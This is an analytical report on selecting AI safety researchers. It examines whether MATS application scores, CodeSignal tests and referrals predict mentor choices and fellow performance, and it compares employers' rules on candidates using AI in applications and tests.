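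Suppose an applicant scores 3 for research, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 3 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. T is 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.8. If their research is directly relevant, the composite is 1.5 + 0.98 + 0.45 = 2.93. If it is distant, R falls to 1.8 and the composite to 2.33. The average among people who reached the mentors was 2.46, so relevance alone can move a good researcher from above average to below it.

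MATS chose these weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would best have predicted the mentors' choices. Research skills would get 57%, mathematics 23%, software engineering 15%, soft skills 5%, and machine-learning engineering 0%. But the new weights raise the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, and part of that gain comes from fitting them to the same 480 people used to test them. They would also make the score better at predicting whom mentors like, who may not be the people who do good research.

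### Whom did the mentors want?

For the summer 2026 round, the analysis can only test whether application scores predict which applicants mentors choose. It has no data on whether mentors are pleased with those applicants' work afterwards.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides 1,683 applicants for experimental research into fifths by composite score:

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached the mentors | Ranked by at least one stream |
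|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 16% | 0.9% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 30% | 2.7% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 31% | 3.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Top fifth | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% |

Even if all 97 ranked applicants in the top fifth were in the top tenth, they would make up only 57% of it. The text beside this table therefore can't be right that applicants in the top tenth had a 60–70% chance of being ranked.

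The composite score predicts whether mentors ranked an applicant with an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 applicants. This figure is partly circular, because the composite determined which applicants mentors saw and could rank. Among the 791 applicants they saw, the AUC is 0.68. The composite evidently captures some of what mentors want, but mentors often disagreed with it.

MATS also gave 393 of these applicants a test of research taste, in which they assessed a research direction in a fictional scenario. The test had an AUC of 0.63 for predicting whether mentors ranked an applicant, about the same as the composite's 0.62 for the same people. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations, 28% of those whose answers met them, 21% of those whose answers nearly met them, and 12% of those whose answers fell below them.

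The taste test had almost no correlation with the composite (0.03), so it may add new information. Using both raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though the 95% interval for the gain just includes zero. Mentors apparently knew the test results, so some of them may have followed the scores. The test was optional for streams, and the people who took it had higher composites than those who didn't.

A writing test for policy applicants did worse. According to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, the 16 applicants whom mentors ranked and the 66 whom they didn't rank both averaged 3.2, although the accompanying text describes the ranked group's scores as "visibly higher".

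At the time of the analysis, nobody could tell whether high scorers on the taste test would do better research, because the summer programme didn't begin until June. The programme ended in August, so MATS can probably check this now.

### The CodeSignal paradox

For three earlier cohorts, the analysis has both application scores and mentors' ratings of the fellows' work. All three took the same CodeSignal coding assessment. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with both outcomes:

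| Cohort | Applicants with scores | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with scores and ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | -0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | -0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

In MATS cohort 9, a random admitted applicant had a 78% chance of having a higher CodeSignal score than a random rejected one. But fellows with high scores got no better ratings than the others once they started work. The analysis calls this a paradox and concludes that MATS should drop CodeSignal or give it less weight.

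The AUCs are less impressive than they look, because CodeSignal was part of the application and reviewers probably used it.

Each of the three correlations is very uncertain. With 57 fellows, for example, a result of -0.11 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.36 to 0.16. But the three cohorts together contain 198 fellows, and their average correlation is about -0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly -0.23 to 0.05. A strong positive correlation among the fellows is therefore unlikely. There could still be one among all applicants, because these data cover only the people MATS selected.

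### How selection hides a useful skill

If an employer selects purely by test score, range restriction weakens the correlation between scores and job performance among the people it hires, but doesn't remove it. Selecting for several strengths can remove the correlation completely, because a weak coder is then hired only if they are unusually good at something else.

Suppose 100 people apply to a fellowship, half of them strong coders and half weak ones. In each half, 35 are ordinary researchers, 10 are good and 5 are exceptional. Strong coding adds two points to the rating a person would get from a mentor, whatever their research ability:

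| | Ordinary researcher | Good researcher | Exceptional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak coder | 35 people, rated 2 | 10 people, rated 4 | 5 people, rated 7 |
| Strong coder | 35 people, rated 4 | 10 people, rated 6 | 5 people, rated 9 |

Among all 100 applicants, coding skill has a correlation of 0.54 with the rating. If the fellowship chooses perfectly, it admits the 20 people who would get a 6 or higher. Five of them are weak coders who are exceptional researchers, and their average rating is 7. The other 15 are strong coders, of whom ten are good researchers rated 6 and five are exceptional researchers rated 9, so they also average 7. The correlation between coding skill and rating among the fellows is therefore zero.

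Dropping the coding test would lower the fellows' average rating from 7 to 6.5, though an analyst who saw only the fellows might advise it. The fellowship would then choose by research ability alone, so it would admit all ten exceptional researchers, whose ratings average 8. It would fill the other ten places from 20 good researchers without knowing which could code, and those ten would average 5.

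In the example, coding skill also predicts admission, which is the other half of the paradox. Fifteen of the 20 people admitted are strong coders, compared with 35 of the 80 rejected, which gives coding skill an AUC of 0.66 for admission.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who got a place with OpenAI's safety team despite scoring 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range. The applicant thought an essay about a research idea was the main reason for the interview.

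CodeSignal scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of mission alignment in all three cohorts (-0.29, -0.33 and -0.14). Together, these results would be very unlikely to arise by chance, though the analysis dismisses them as small and inconsistent. We would expect this pattern if weak coders got in partly because they cared a lot about AI risk. Another possible explanation is that strong coders care less about AI risk in general.

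### How large could the hidden effect be?

A formula gives a rough answer. Suppose MATS admits the people who make the best overall impression. Let r be the correlation between coding scores and later performance among all applicants, a the correlation between coding scores and the impression, and b the correlation between performance and the impression. Admission reduces the variance of the impression by a share k. The correlation among the people admitted is then

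r′ = (r − abk) / √((1 − a²k)(1 − b²k))

This follows from splitting coding scores and performance each into a part that the impression predicts and a remainder. The predicted parts contribute ab to the covariance, and the remainders contribute r − ab. Among the people admitted, the first contribution shrinks to ab(1 − k) and the second stays the same, so the covariance becomes r − abk. The denominator adjusts for the smaller spread of coding scores and performance in this group.

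About 11% of the applicants with CodeSignal scores were admitted, which makes k about 0.83 if impressions follow a bell curve. The AUCs for admission imply that a is about 0.45. Nobody knows b, but 0.4 would be decent for a selection process. With these values, abk is about 0.15.

A coding test with a correlation of 0.15 among all applicants would therefore have a correlation of zero among fellows. A test with no predictive value would have a correlation of about -0.18 among fellows. Both values lie inside the interval of -0.23 to 0.05 from the three cohorts, so the data are consistent with either a useless test or a slightly useful one.

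The observed average of -0.09 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 among applicants. If b were 0.6, the correlation would be about 0.15, and if b were 0.2, it would be about zero. CodeSignal therefore looks like a weak predictor of mentors' ratings, well below the 0.33 found for work samples in general hiring research. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every applicant faces the same overall judgement, while selection criteria differ between streams.

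### What do mentors' ratings measure?

Mentors rate each fellow's skill in the research area, execution of the research, knowledge of AI safety, and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these four ratings, depending on the cohort. If every pair of ratings has the same correlation r, this share is (1 + 3r)/4, so r is roughly 0.47 to 0.59.

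The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression influences every rating. That probably explains some of it, but people who are good at one part of research may also be good at the others. Either way, a mentor's rating for execution reflects their overall opinion of the fellow as well as their view of the fellow's experiments, and a coding test can't be expected to predict that very well.

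Mentors also differ in how strict they are, so a 6 from a demanding mentor may mean the same as an 8 from a generous one. With about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, many mentors supervise only one or two people, so these differences add noise to the ratings and make every predictor look weaker.

Reviewers grade fellows' research plans during the programme, which gives a second measure of performance. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. The grades correlated even less with whether the fellow later published. One of these measures may be poor, or they may assess different things, since a good planner might execute badly. An application score that predicts one could easily fail to predict the other.

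Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows have changed little over four cohorts, staying between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. The share of fellows rated 8 or higher varied more. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports no clear improvement and gives a range of 25–35% in its text, but its table shows 22%, 33%, 25% and then 40% in cohort 9, when MATS first added some central review. The 40% is mildly encouraging for central review, but different mentors rated each cohort, so it could also reflect more generous rating.

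### What the rest of the application predicts

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines several parts of the application in one model. For cohort 7, the model uses the CodeSignal score, education and counts of relevant experience. For cohorts 8 and 9, it also uses reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

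The model explains 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 of the variance in ratings. (The text says less than 25%, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts.) These numbers flatter the application, because any model fits the people used to build it better than it will fit new ones. With p predictors and n people, even random numbers explain p/(n − 1) of the variance on average. The predictors appear to number five in cohort 7 and nine in the others:

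| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The application for cohort 7 therefore did not detectably predict ratings. The standard adjustment for the number of predictors reduces R² to about 0.23 for cohort 8 and 0.12 for cohort 9, equivalent to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.34. Both correlations would be respectable in general hiring research, although the one for cohort 9 could still be due to chance.

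Most of the predictive power seems to come from the reviewers' scores. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four reviewer scores alone explain 16% of the variance in performance in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9, about 11 percentage points more than random numbers would. Counts of experience that an AI model extracted from applicants' CVs explain 5% and 6%, barely more than random numbers would.

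This doesn't show that human reviewers predict performance better than AI ones. The comparison used only the raw counts, whereas in the summer 2026 process AI models scored research and technical skills in much more detail. It is also unclear when reviewers scored the cohort 8 applications. Another page describes that round as fully decentralized, so reviewers may have scored the applications later, when they could have known how the fellows had done.

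The evidence is weak for the overview's recommendation to keep the publication-record score as the most consistent signal across cohorts. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* fits models that predict which fellows later published, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. But the cohorts contain only 21 to 87 fellows, and by a rough calculation, the same models would reach about 0.7 to 0.8 with random numbers as inputs. Reviewers' scores for publication record exist for only two cohorts, where they contributed most to the model.

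Past publications probably predict future ones at least somewhat, because someone who has published before knows how to finish a paper and may have co-authors ready for the next one. But publishing is a narrow definition of success for a researcher whose best work might be an internal tool or a negative result.

### Should MATS drop CodeSignal?

Dropping the test is defensible, but the correlations among fellows are not a good enough reason to do it. A fellowship needs to know how much a coding score helps predict performance when it already knows an applicant's other strengths. A near-zero correlation among fellows doesn't show this, because they were admitted partly for those strengths.

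In the summer 2026 round, adding the CodeSignal test to the composite raised the AUC from 0.677 to 0.688 for predicting which applicants mentors would rank, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*. This very small gain supports dropping the test if the aim is to predict mentors' choices, but it doesn't show whether the test would help predict how well fellows perform.

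Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that set its own five-hour research-engineering test, which provides a check independent of MATS's scoring. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* covers the 87 people who finished the test. Their results correlated at 0.15 with CodeSignal and at 0.05 with the composite, and both intervals include zero. On this evidence, MATS would have more reason to drop the composite than CodeSignal, but a sample of 87 people who had already passed several rounds of selection isn't enough to justify dropping either.

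MATS also let 14 people with top CodeSignal scores through to the mentors after the normal process had rejected them. Mentors ranked five of them (36%). MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* calls this a clear success because mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. But the low scorers had an average composite of 0.06, compared with 2.55 for the high CodeSignal scorers, so it is unsurprising that none were ranked. A fairer comparison is with everyone who reached the mentors, of whom 19% were ranked. The high CodeSignal scorers did better than that, but with only 14 people, their true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 61%.

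Coding skill probably also matters more in some streams than in others. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* finds that mentors working on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they try to, favour software engineering, while interpretability mentors care more about mathematics and research skills. A coding test could therefore predict performance well in control streams and poorly in interpretability streams, and a single correlation for the whole cohort would hide the difference. MATS could keep the test only for streams that involve a lot of engineering.

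MATS still uses a coding test but has changed it. In the autumn 2026 round, applicants for experimental research spent about an hour and a half writing evaluations of AI-generated answers, with help from an AI assistant. For winter 2027, MATS tells applicants to expect one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, with three to five hours for the coding part. A test closer to the work may well predict performance better than CodeSignal did, but it also takes more of applicants' time, so justifying it requires better evidence.

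### Other selective programmes

No AI safety employer seems to have published data comparing application scores with later performance. The closest evidence comes from American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to become medical researchers. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues compared students' application data with how they did on the programme and in their later careers. None of the measures, alone or in combination, predicted performance, later research effort or choice of workplace, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths of students.

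The MD-PhD students had all passed a demanding selection process, so the same problem applies. The results suggest that small differences between successful applicants mean little, but they don't show that the programmes could have admitted people at random.

### How MATS could find out

The best remedy is to admit some applicants without considering their coding scores. MATS could reserve 20 places in each cohort for a lottery among applicants who meet a basic standard on everything else. It would record their coding scores but hide them from the mentors, who would later rate these fellows the same way as the others. Weak coders who entered through the lottery wouldn't need to be better at something else to get in.

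To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, MATS would need about 194 people admitted by lottery. With 20 lottery places per cohort, that would take ten cohorts, or more than three years at three cohorts a year, and MATS would have to keep the same test throughout. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take about 780 people. Several fellowships could reach these sample sizes sooner by sharing a test and pooling their results.

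Ratings would also be better if a second researcher judged each fellow's finished work without knowing their name or test scores. This would reduce the influence of the mentor's general impression of the fellow and of how strictly the mentor rates. Another rating a year or two later would show whether the fellow can work without a mentor. MATS could also publish its prediction model before a cohort starts and test it on the new fellows, so that chance patterns in old data don't inflate the model's measured accuracy.

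Following up rejected applicants, of whom there are about 2,000 in a large round, would be cheaper than a lottery. MATS could check which of them later published safety research or got jobs in the field, and whether those people had scored higher than the rest. It should compare rejected applicants only with each other, because the fellowship itself helps people publish and find work. The results would be noisy, but they would cover the applicants whom mentors' ratings leave out.

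## How much do referrals and personal networks decide?

Personal contacts influence who applies for alignment jobs, and a study of rejected applicants would miss this effect because it would leave out everyone who never applied. Contacts can also get an application read or persuade an employer to trust it. MATS interviewed employers and funders and concluded that the best evidence for a candidate is that the employer has worked with them, or that a trusted colleague has and recommends them. It considers this far more informative than interviews, credentials or publications.

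### Four ways contacts can help

Personal networks can affect who hears about a job. Sapora (2026), who applied to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, notes that many companies advertise on LinkedIn and X. For some internships, an application counts only if the candidate fills in a form linked from a post there. People who find the post because they follow the right researchers have shown some interest in the field, so they may be more suitable than average. But an equally able engineer who doesn't use X can miss the post. Short deadlines make that more likely. The Effective Altruism Foundation accepted applications for only two weeks because of other commitments, and would have preferred eight.

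Some people hear about a job but need encouragement to apply. Two of the four candidates who reached the foundation's trial week applied only after the foundation persuaded them. Encouragement from someone who has seen a candidate's work is based on knowledge of their ability. But people who know nobody at the employer don't get this encouragement, and some of them will wrongly decide they aren't good enough.

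A referral can also get a candidate past the first screen. Sapora heard nothing from Anthropic until a former colleague who had recently joined referred her. At Google DeepMind, she applied for three roles, two of them with referrals, and got interviews for one of those two and for the role without a referral. She considers referrals useful but not necessary. One person's applications can't show how much a referral raises the odds. A colleague who knows something that isn't on the CV can prevent a mistaken rejection at this stage. But if the number of interviews is fixed, each candidate who gets one through a referral displaces someone else.

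In MATS's summer 2026 round, one mentor had already trained 23 of the applicants, 14 of whom failed the central screening. According to MATS, eight of those 14 still made a mentor's list of people to accept, compared with none of the 892 other applicants for experimental research who failed. Five of the nine trainees who passed made a list, almost the same proportion, so the screening score made little difference once a mentor knew someone. The mentor who had trained them ran a separate selection process and may have ranked them personally, so this doesn't show that anyone else would have chosen them.

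A reference is more useful to an employer when the referee gives praise less freely. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates would do a job well. If their professors praise all 20 and 72 of the other 80, a praised candidate has a 22% chance of being suitable, compared with 20% for a candidate picked at random. If former colleagues strongly recommend 12 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80, a strongly recommended candidate has a 60% chance. The people MATS interviewed had little use for academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant", but they gave a lot of weight to recommendations from safety researchers whose standards they knew.

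The Effective Altruism Foundation also found its reference calls very helpful and considered making them earlier in the process. Andrew Draganov of Arcadia Impact ranked references alongside the work test as the best evidence of research ability.

An employer learns how strict referees are by hiring people they recommend and seeing how those hires turn out. A candidate from another field may have a former manager who is just as strict, but the employer can't know that. References also make it risky to complain about hiring. One job seeker interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said they hold back criticism of an organization's hiring when it also acts as a reference and is in close contact with other possible employers.

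### Where Open Philanthropy found its best applicants

When Open Philanthropy hired research analysts in 2018, it advertised on its website, on social media and in a podcast. It also emailed university departments and several mailing lists, and contacted promising people directly. Muehlhauser reports how the most successful applicants had come to apply:

| Group | People | Came through several sources in existing networks | Might not have applied without encouragement |
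|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores on the work tests | 58 | 90% | 26% |
| Invited to the trial | 17 | At least 10 | 7 |
| Hired | 5 | At least 2 | 3 |

None of the 58 came from cold outreach, meaning messages to people with no connection to the organization. Muehlhauser concluded that the best performers came overwhelmingly from existing networks.

This doesn't show that people in those networks were more capable, because he doesn't say how many of the other applicants came from the same networks. About 52 of the top 58 applicants came through the networks and 6 didn't. Suppose 800 people applied. If 400 of them came through the networks, 13% of those 400 reached the top group, compared with 1.5% of everyone else. If 720 did, the rates would be 7.2% and 7.5%, which are almost the same. If 760 did, outsiders would have been about twice as likely as insiders to reach the top group.

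The result for cold outreach has the same problem. With 800 applicants, 58 places in the top group and only 10 people recruited by cold outreach, there would be a 47% chance that none of the 10 reached the top group even if they were as good as everyone else. If cold outreach had brought in 50 people and none had reached the top group, the chance of that result would be about 2%, which would be fairly strong evidence that cold outreach finds weaker candidates.

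Even with complete figures, the scores might overstate the insiders' ability. Open Philanthropy marked the tests anonymously, so the markers couldn't favour their friends. But the tests could still reward knowledge that people pick up from friends, and Muehlhauser suspected that one did. Suppose insiders and outsiders are equally able, but familiarity with the subject adds half a standard deviation to insiders' scores. If the pass mark is 1.5 standard deviations above the outsiders' average, 16% of insiders and 7% of outsiders pass, even with anonymous marking.

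Encouragement probably brought in some good people. Muehlhauser thought 15 of the 58 had at least a 25% chance of not applying without it, so Open Philanthropy would have expected to lose about four or more of them if it had encouraged no one.

People who might not have applied made up 26% of the best test-takers, 41% of those invited to the trial and 60% of those hired. Open Philanthropy's staff may have been good at spotting talent. They may also have favoured people they had personally encouraged, because the trial wasn't anonymous. With only five hires, the rise could also be due to chance.

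### Community involvement and progress through hiring

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement and runs the EA Global conferences, has published an analysis of its own job applicants, including those it rejected. *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?* (AK. and West, 2022) covers 492 applications for eight roles. On the application form, applicants ticked which of 11 kinds of involvement in the movement applied to them.

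The table gives the odds ratios for four of them. The odds of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high for people with that kind of involvement. A dash means the analysis found no statistically significant relation.

| Kind of involvement | First sift | Screening interview | Trial task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had read one of three well-known books on effective altruism or existential risk | 2.80 | — | — |
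| Had attended EA Global or a similar retreat | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.26 |
| Had chosen a job or degree on effective altruist principles | — | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours | — | — | — |

These ratios are easier to understand as probabilities. In the model for the first sift, someone with no involvement had odds of 0.16, which is a 14% chance of passing. Having read one of the books raised this to 31%, and having also attended a conference raised it to 53%. (The first sift needs some caution, because the analysis gives the pass rate as 44% but the number of people who passed as 360, which is 73% of 492.)

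The conference effect seems to persist through all three stages partly because the models for the interview and the trial task count applicants who never reached those stages as having failed them. People who did better at the first sift will therefore appear to do better later, even if they were no better at the interview or the task. AK. and West say most of the disadvantage for applicants with no involvement arises before the interview. The analysis also tested 11 kinds of involvement at three stages, so one or two of the 33 results would probably look significant by chance.

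The negative result for choosing a job or degree on effective altruist principles shows how unreliable self-reports can be. Ben West's explanation is that people on the edge of the movement readily say they have done this, while the most committed apply a stricter standard. An employer that used the question to find committed people would have tended to pick less committed ones.

AK. and West advise hiring managers not to filter strongly on reported involvement. A follow-up, *Predictors of success in hiring CEA’s Full-Stack Engineer*, looked at 85 applicants for one of the roles and reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about simple rules such as a minimum number of years of experience.

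None of the eight roles was in alignment research. They included an executive assistant, a community liaison and a product manager, at an organization that supports the community. Knowing that community is a qualification for some of these jobs, so the effect of knowing it should be smaller in a hiring round for research engineers. The analysis has data on who advanced but not on who did the job well, and the answers on the form may have influenced managers.

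### References in the MATS data

MATS has data on both selection and later ratings. Applicants for summer 2026 could name up to two referees, and an AI model sorted these by where they worked. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how often mentors ranked applicants with and without each type of referee. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* makes the same comparison for mentors' ratings of 86 fellows in cohort 9, an earlier group:

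| Type of referee | Ranked, with | Ranked, without | Average rating, with | Average rating, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 19.6% | 7.2% | 7.65 | 7.31 |
| Academic in AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% | 7.18 | 7.67 |
| Government or policy organization | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.30 | 7.45 |
| AI or machine-learning industry | 10.2% | 8.3% | 7.19 | 7.52 |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 9.2% | 7.15 | 7.46 |

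Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization were almost three times as likely to be on a mentor's list as those without one. The reference itself may not account for all of the difference, because people with such referees have usually done some work in the field, which mentors could also see in the rest of the application. But mentors could read the references too, so they may have favoured applicants whose referees they knew.

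A safety reference was also far from essential. Of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked, 140 had no referee at a safety organization. Among the 791 applicants for experimental research who reached the mentors, having such a referee predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. This implies that ranked applicants were about 14 percentage points more likely than unranked ones to have a safety referee. Using the number of references and all their types raised the AUC to 0.63.

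The link between having a safety referee and later performance is weaker. The 32 fellows in cohort 9 with a safety referee got ratings about a third of a point higher than the other 54. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is a guess, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. In a group of 59 fellows, the reviewers' scores explained 18.3% of the variance in ratings, and adding the type of referee did not increase that share.

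Academic references show the reverse pattern. Applicants who had them were more likely to be selected, but received lower ratings as fellows. This doesn't show that professors recommend the wrong people. Fellows could name only two referees, so naming an academic left less room for a safety researcher. Selection can also distort comparisons among fellows, as it does for coding scores. And because the analysis compared seven types of referee, one large gap would be unsurprising even by chance.

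MATS's overview recommends showing reviewers more prominently which applicants have a safety referee. This seems unwise, because it would favour people with contacts without predicting performance any better. Reviewers would learn more from what the referee wrote. The analysis covers only where referees worked, so it doesn't test Draganov's view that references are good evidence. MATS could test that view by having someone who doesn't know how past fellows turned out score the content of their references, then comparing the scores with the mentors' ratings.

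### A small field in a few cities

Critics worry that a field that hires through its contacts will keep hiring the same kind of person. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, in the AI publication Transformer, describes a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often work, live and socialize together. Funders and employers also overlap. METR has hired former staff of two funders and of 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and is also Transformer's main funder.

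One person's opinion of a job applicant can count several times. A mentor's reference, whether lukewarm or good, may reach five employers and a funder, some of whom may know the mentor socially. An applicant whose referees don't know one another depends less on any single judgement.

The critics also think that insularity harms the research. Transformer quotes a paper on studies of scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that a small, overlapping group of authors, all worried about advanced AI, may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. It compares this risk to the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. This criticism is mainly about publishing, but hiring through friends makes the problem worse by keeping out people who would raise objections.

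According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), one of the most common complaints in a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts two years earlier was that the field was too insular. The article adds that the field has few women, particularly in technical roles.

People from other professions also face assumptions about their background. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had told them former government staff are too rigid for AI safety work. The commenter replied that public health workers constantly design responses to new problems with too little information. An employer that hires mostly from its own network is unlikely to have worked with public health workers, so it may not know this.

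### Why employers still rely on people they know

Employers defend hiring through personal contacts mainly by saying that it saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger from the beginning. This matters most for teams with few senior people, which would struggle to recover from a bad hire.

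Another argument for referrals is that they help employers find people who share their aims. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers want people who can explain why AI risk matters to them and, ideally, have made career choices that reflect this. A colleague who has known a candidate for years can judge that better than an interviewer. But these employers don't insist on experience in AI safety.

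The argument from shared aims also applies to some jobs more than others. Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks deep mission alignment is very useful in leaders and people who work independently, but says many roles in finance, law, marketing and human resources don't need it. He also thinks some jobs depend on specialist knowledge or connections. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 evidence review, similarly reports that organizations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, while people who run programmes or manage talent usually need to know it. The review describes personal connections as the most promising way in for candidates without a research background.

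Research jobs fall between these cases. Researchers who choose their own questions are hard to supervise, so trust matters, but much of the evidence that a candidate is trustworthy can come from outside the alignment community. A manager who saw a candidate withdraw a result that made them look good can vouch for their honesty, whether the work was on AI safety or drug trials.

This defence supports relying on people who have seen the candidate work. It gives much less support for relying on an employee's recommendation of someone they met at a conference. Employers could tell the two kinds of referral apart by asking each referrer how long they worked with the candidate, what they worked on, and how the candidate compares with others they have supervised.

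### What employers have tried

In 2018, Open Philanthropy tried to reach a wider range of people by advertising through Jopwell, a recruiting platform for Black, Latino and Native American professionals, and by writing to individuals from underrepresented groups. Muehlhauser still called the lack of diversity among applicants a failure of sourcing. Anonymous marking couldn't solve this because it only affects how markers treat the people who apply.

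Staff at the Effective Altruism Foundation marked applicants anonymously and made their first decisions before seeing names. They could then add people to the next stage but not remove anyone. This rule kept staff from dropping people they turned out not to know. It still allowed them to add a friend, though in the end they made no changes.

Targeted encouragement has the most promising results. Two of the foundation's four trial candidates, and perhaps three of Open Philanthropy's five hires, had been encouraged to apply. But employers can only encourage people they know about. The foundation reduced this problem by asking the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours for names, but those organizations belong to the same movement. A general invitation to ask questions would reach more people, and the foundation considered holding a public question session for anyone unsure about applying.

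Employers can also refer good candidates they reject. Open Philanthropy offered to introduce some of its strongest rejected applicants to other organizations, but when Muehlhauser wrote, it was too early to know how many got jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes let applicants whom other programmes narrowly rejected skip straight to an interview. This would give applicants without personal connections something close to a referral, based on their test results.

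Fellowships can give newcomers contacts they lack. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 24 people credited professional connections for their later success, slightly more than credited a mentor's reference. People MATS interviewed suggested giving every fellow a standard evaluation at the end of the program, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers who don't know the mentor could then compare fellows more easily, if mentors don't give everyone top marks. However, this only helps the few applicants who get into a fellowship.

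An employer can check fairly easily whether it relies too much on referrals by recording who had one and comparing how referred and other candidates do on the next anonymous test. Suppose 100 referred candidates and 100 others reach the test. If 30 of the referred candidates and 50 of the others pass, the employer has probably given referrals too much weight and should test more candidates without one. If the referred candidates do better, the employer should check whether familiarity with the field helps on the test before concluding that they are more capable.

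## May candidates use AI in applications and tests?

Anonymous tests protect candidates without connections only if the scores reflect what the candidates can do. AI can now write a passable application and complete many take-home tests, so employers have to decide how much AI help to allow. Alignment organizations differ so much on this that one might disqualify an applicant for using AI, while another would probably fail the same person for refusing to use it.

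### Anthropic's change of policy

In early 2025, Anthropic asked applicants not to use AI assistants while applying. Willison (2025) published the request, which appeared above the question "Why do you want to work at Anthropic?" Applicants had to answer "Yes" to confirm they agreed. Anthropic explained that it wanted to understand applicants' interest in the company "without mediation through an AI system" and to see how well they communicated unaided.

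In *AI company Anthropic’s ironic warning to job candidates*, Burleigh (2025) reported that the request applied to every job, although Anthropic encourages its staff to use AI at work. Burleigh also cited a 2024 survey in which about 80% of hiring managers disliked AI-generated CVs and cover letters, and another in which 57% of candidates had used ChatGPT in their applications.

Anthropic relaxed the rule that July. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) lets applicants use Claude to refine their applications after they write the first draft themselves. They can ask Claude how to put numbers on a project they led, for example, but not to write their answers. They may also use it to practise for interviews. They must do take-homes and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

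Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, suggested that the old ban was hard to enforce and looked unfair when Anthropic used Claude in its own hiring. But the reversal was only partial, because AI remained banned in most tests. In late October 2026, TechSpot reported that the restriction on take-homes and live interviews was still in place. Anthropic can make exceptions, as it did for the performance engineers' take-home that Claude later mastered.

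### Rules at other organizations

Google DeepMind's safety team lets candidates use coding agents without limit in engineering interviews, and it expects most candidates who don't use them to fail. Its job advertisement has no rule about using AI in the written application.

MATS has the strictest published rule on writing. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, applicants may not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a form or work test permits it. MATS monitors for violations and may disqualify applicants for them. Some tests do permit it, such as the autumn 2026 exercise in which applicants used an AI assistant to evaluate AI-generated answers.

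The British government is more permissive about AI in applications. The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for research scientists and engineers, lets applicants use AI for support, but every example must be true and come from their own experience. The institute may withdraw an application if the applicant presents AI-generated ideas as their own. The Civil Service's *A candidate’s guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment* bars AI from live assessments and from tests of personality and ability, such as numerical tests. It doesn't mention take-home coding tasks, so candidates should ask whether they may use AI in those.

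Coefficient Giving asks applicants not to use language models for their answers on its *Expression of Interest*, a general form for people who don't see a suitable vacancy. The table compares these rules. A dash means the organization's published guidance doesn't cover that stage.

| Organization | Written application | Take-home or work test | Live interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Own first draft, then AI may refine it | No AI unless told otherwise | No AI unless told otherwise |
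| Google DeepMind's safety team | — | — | Coding agents allowed in all engineering interviews |
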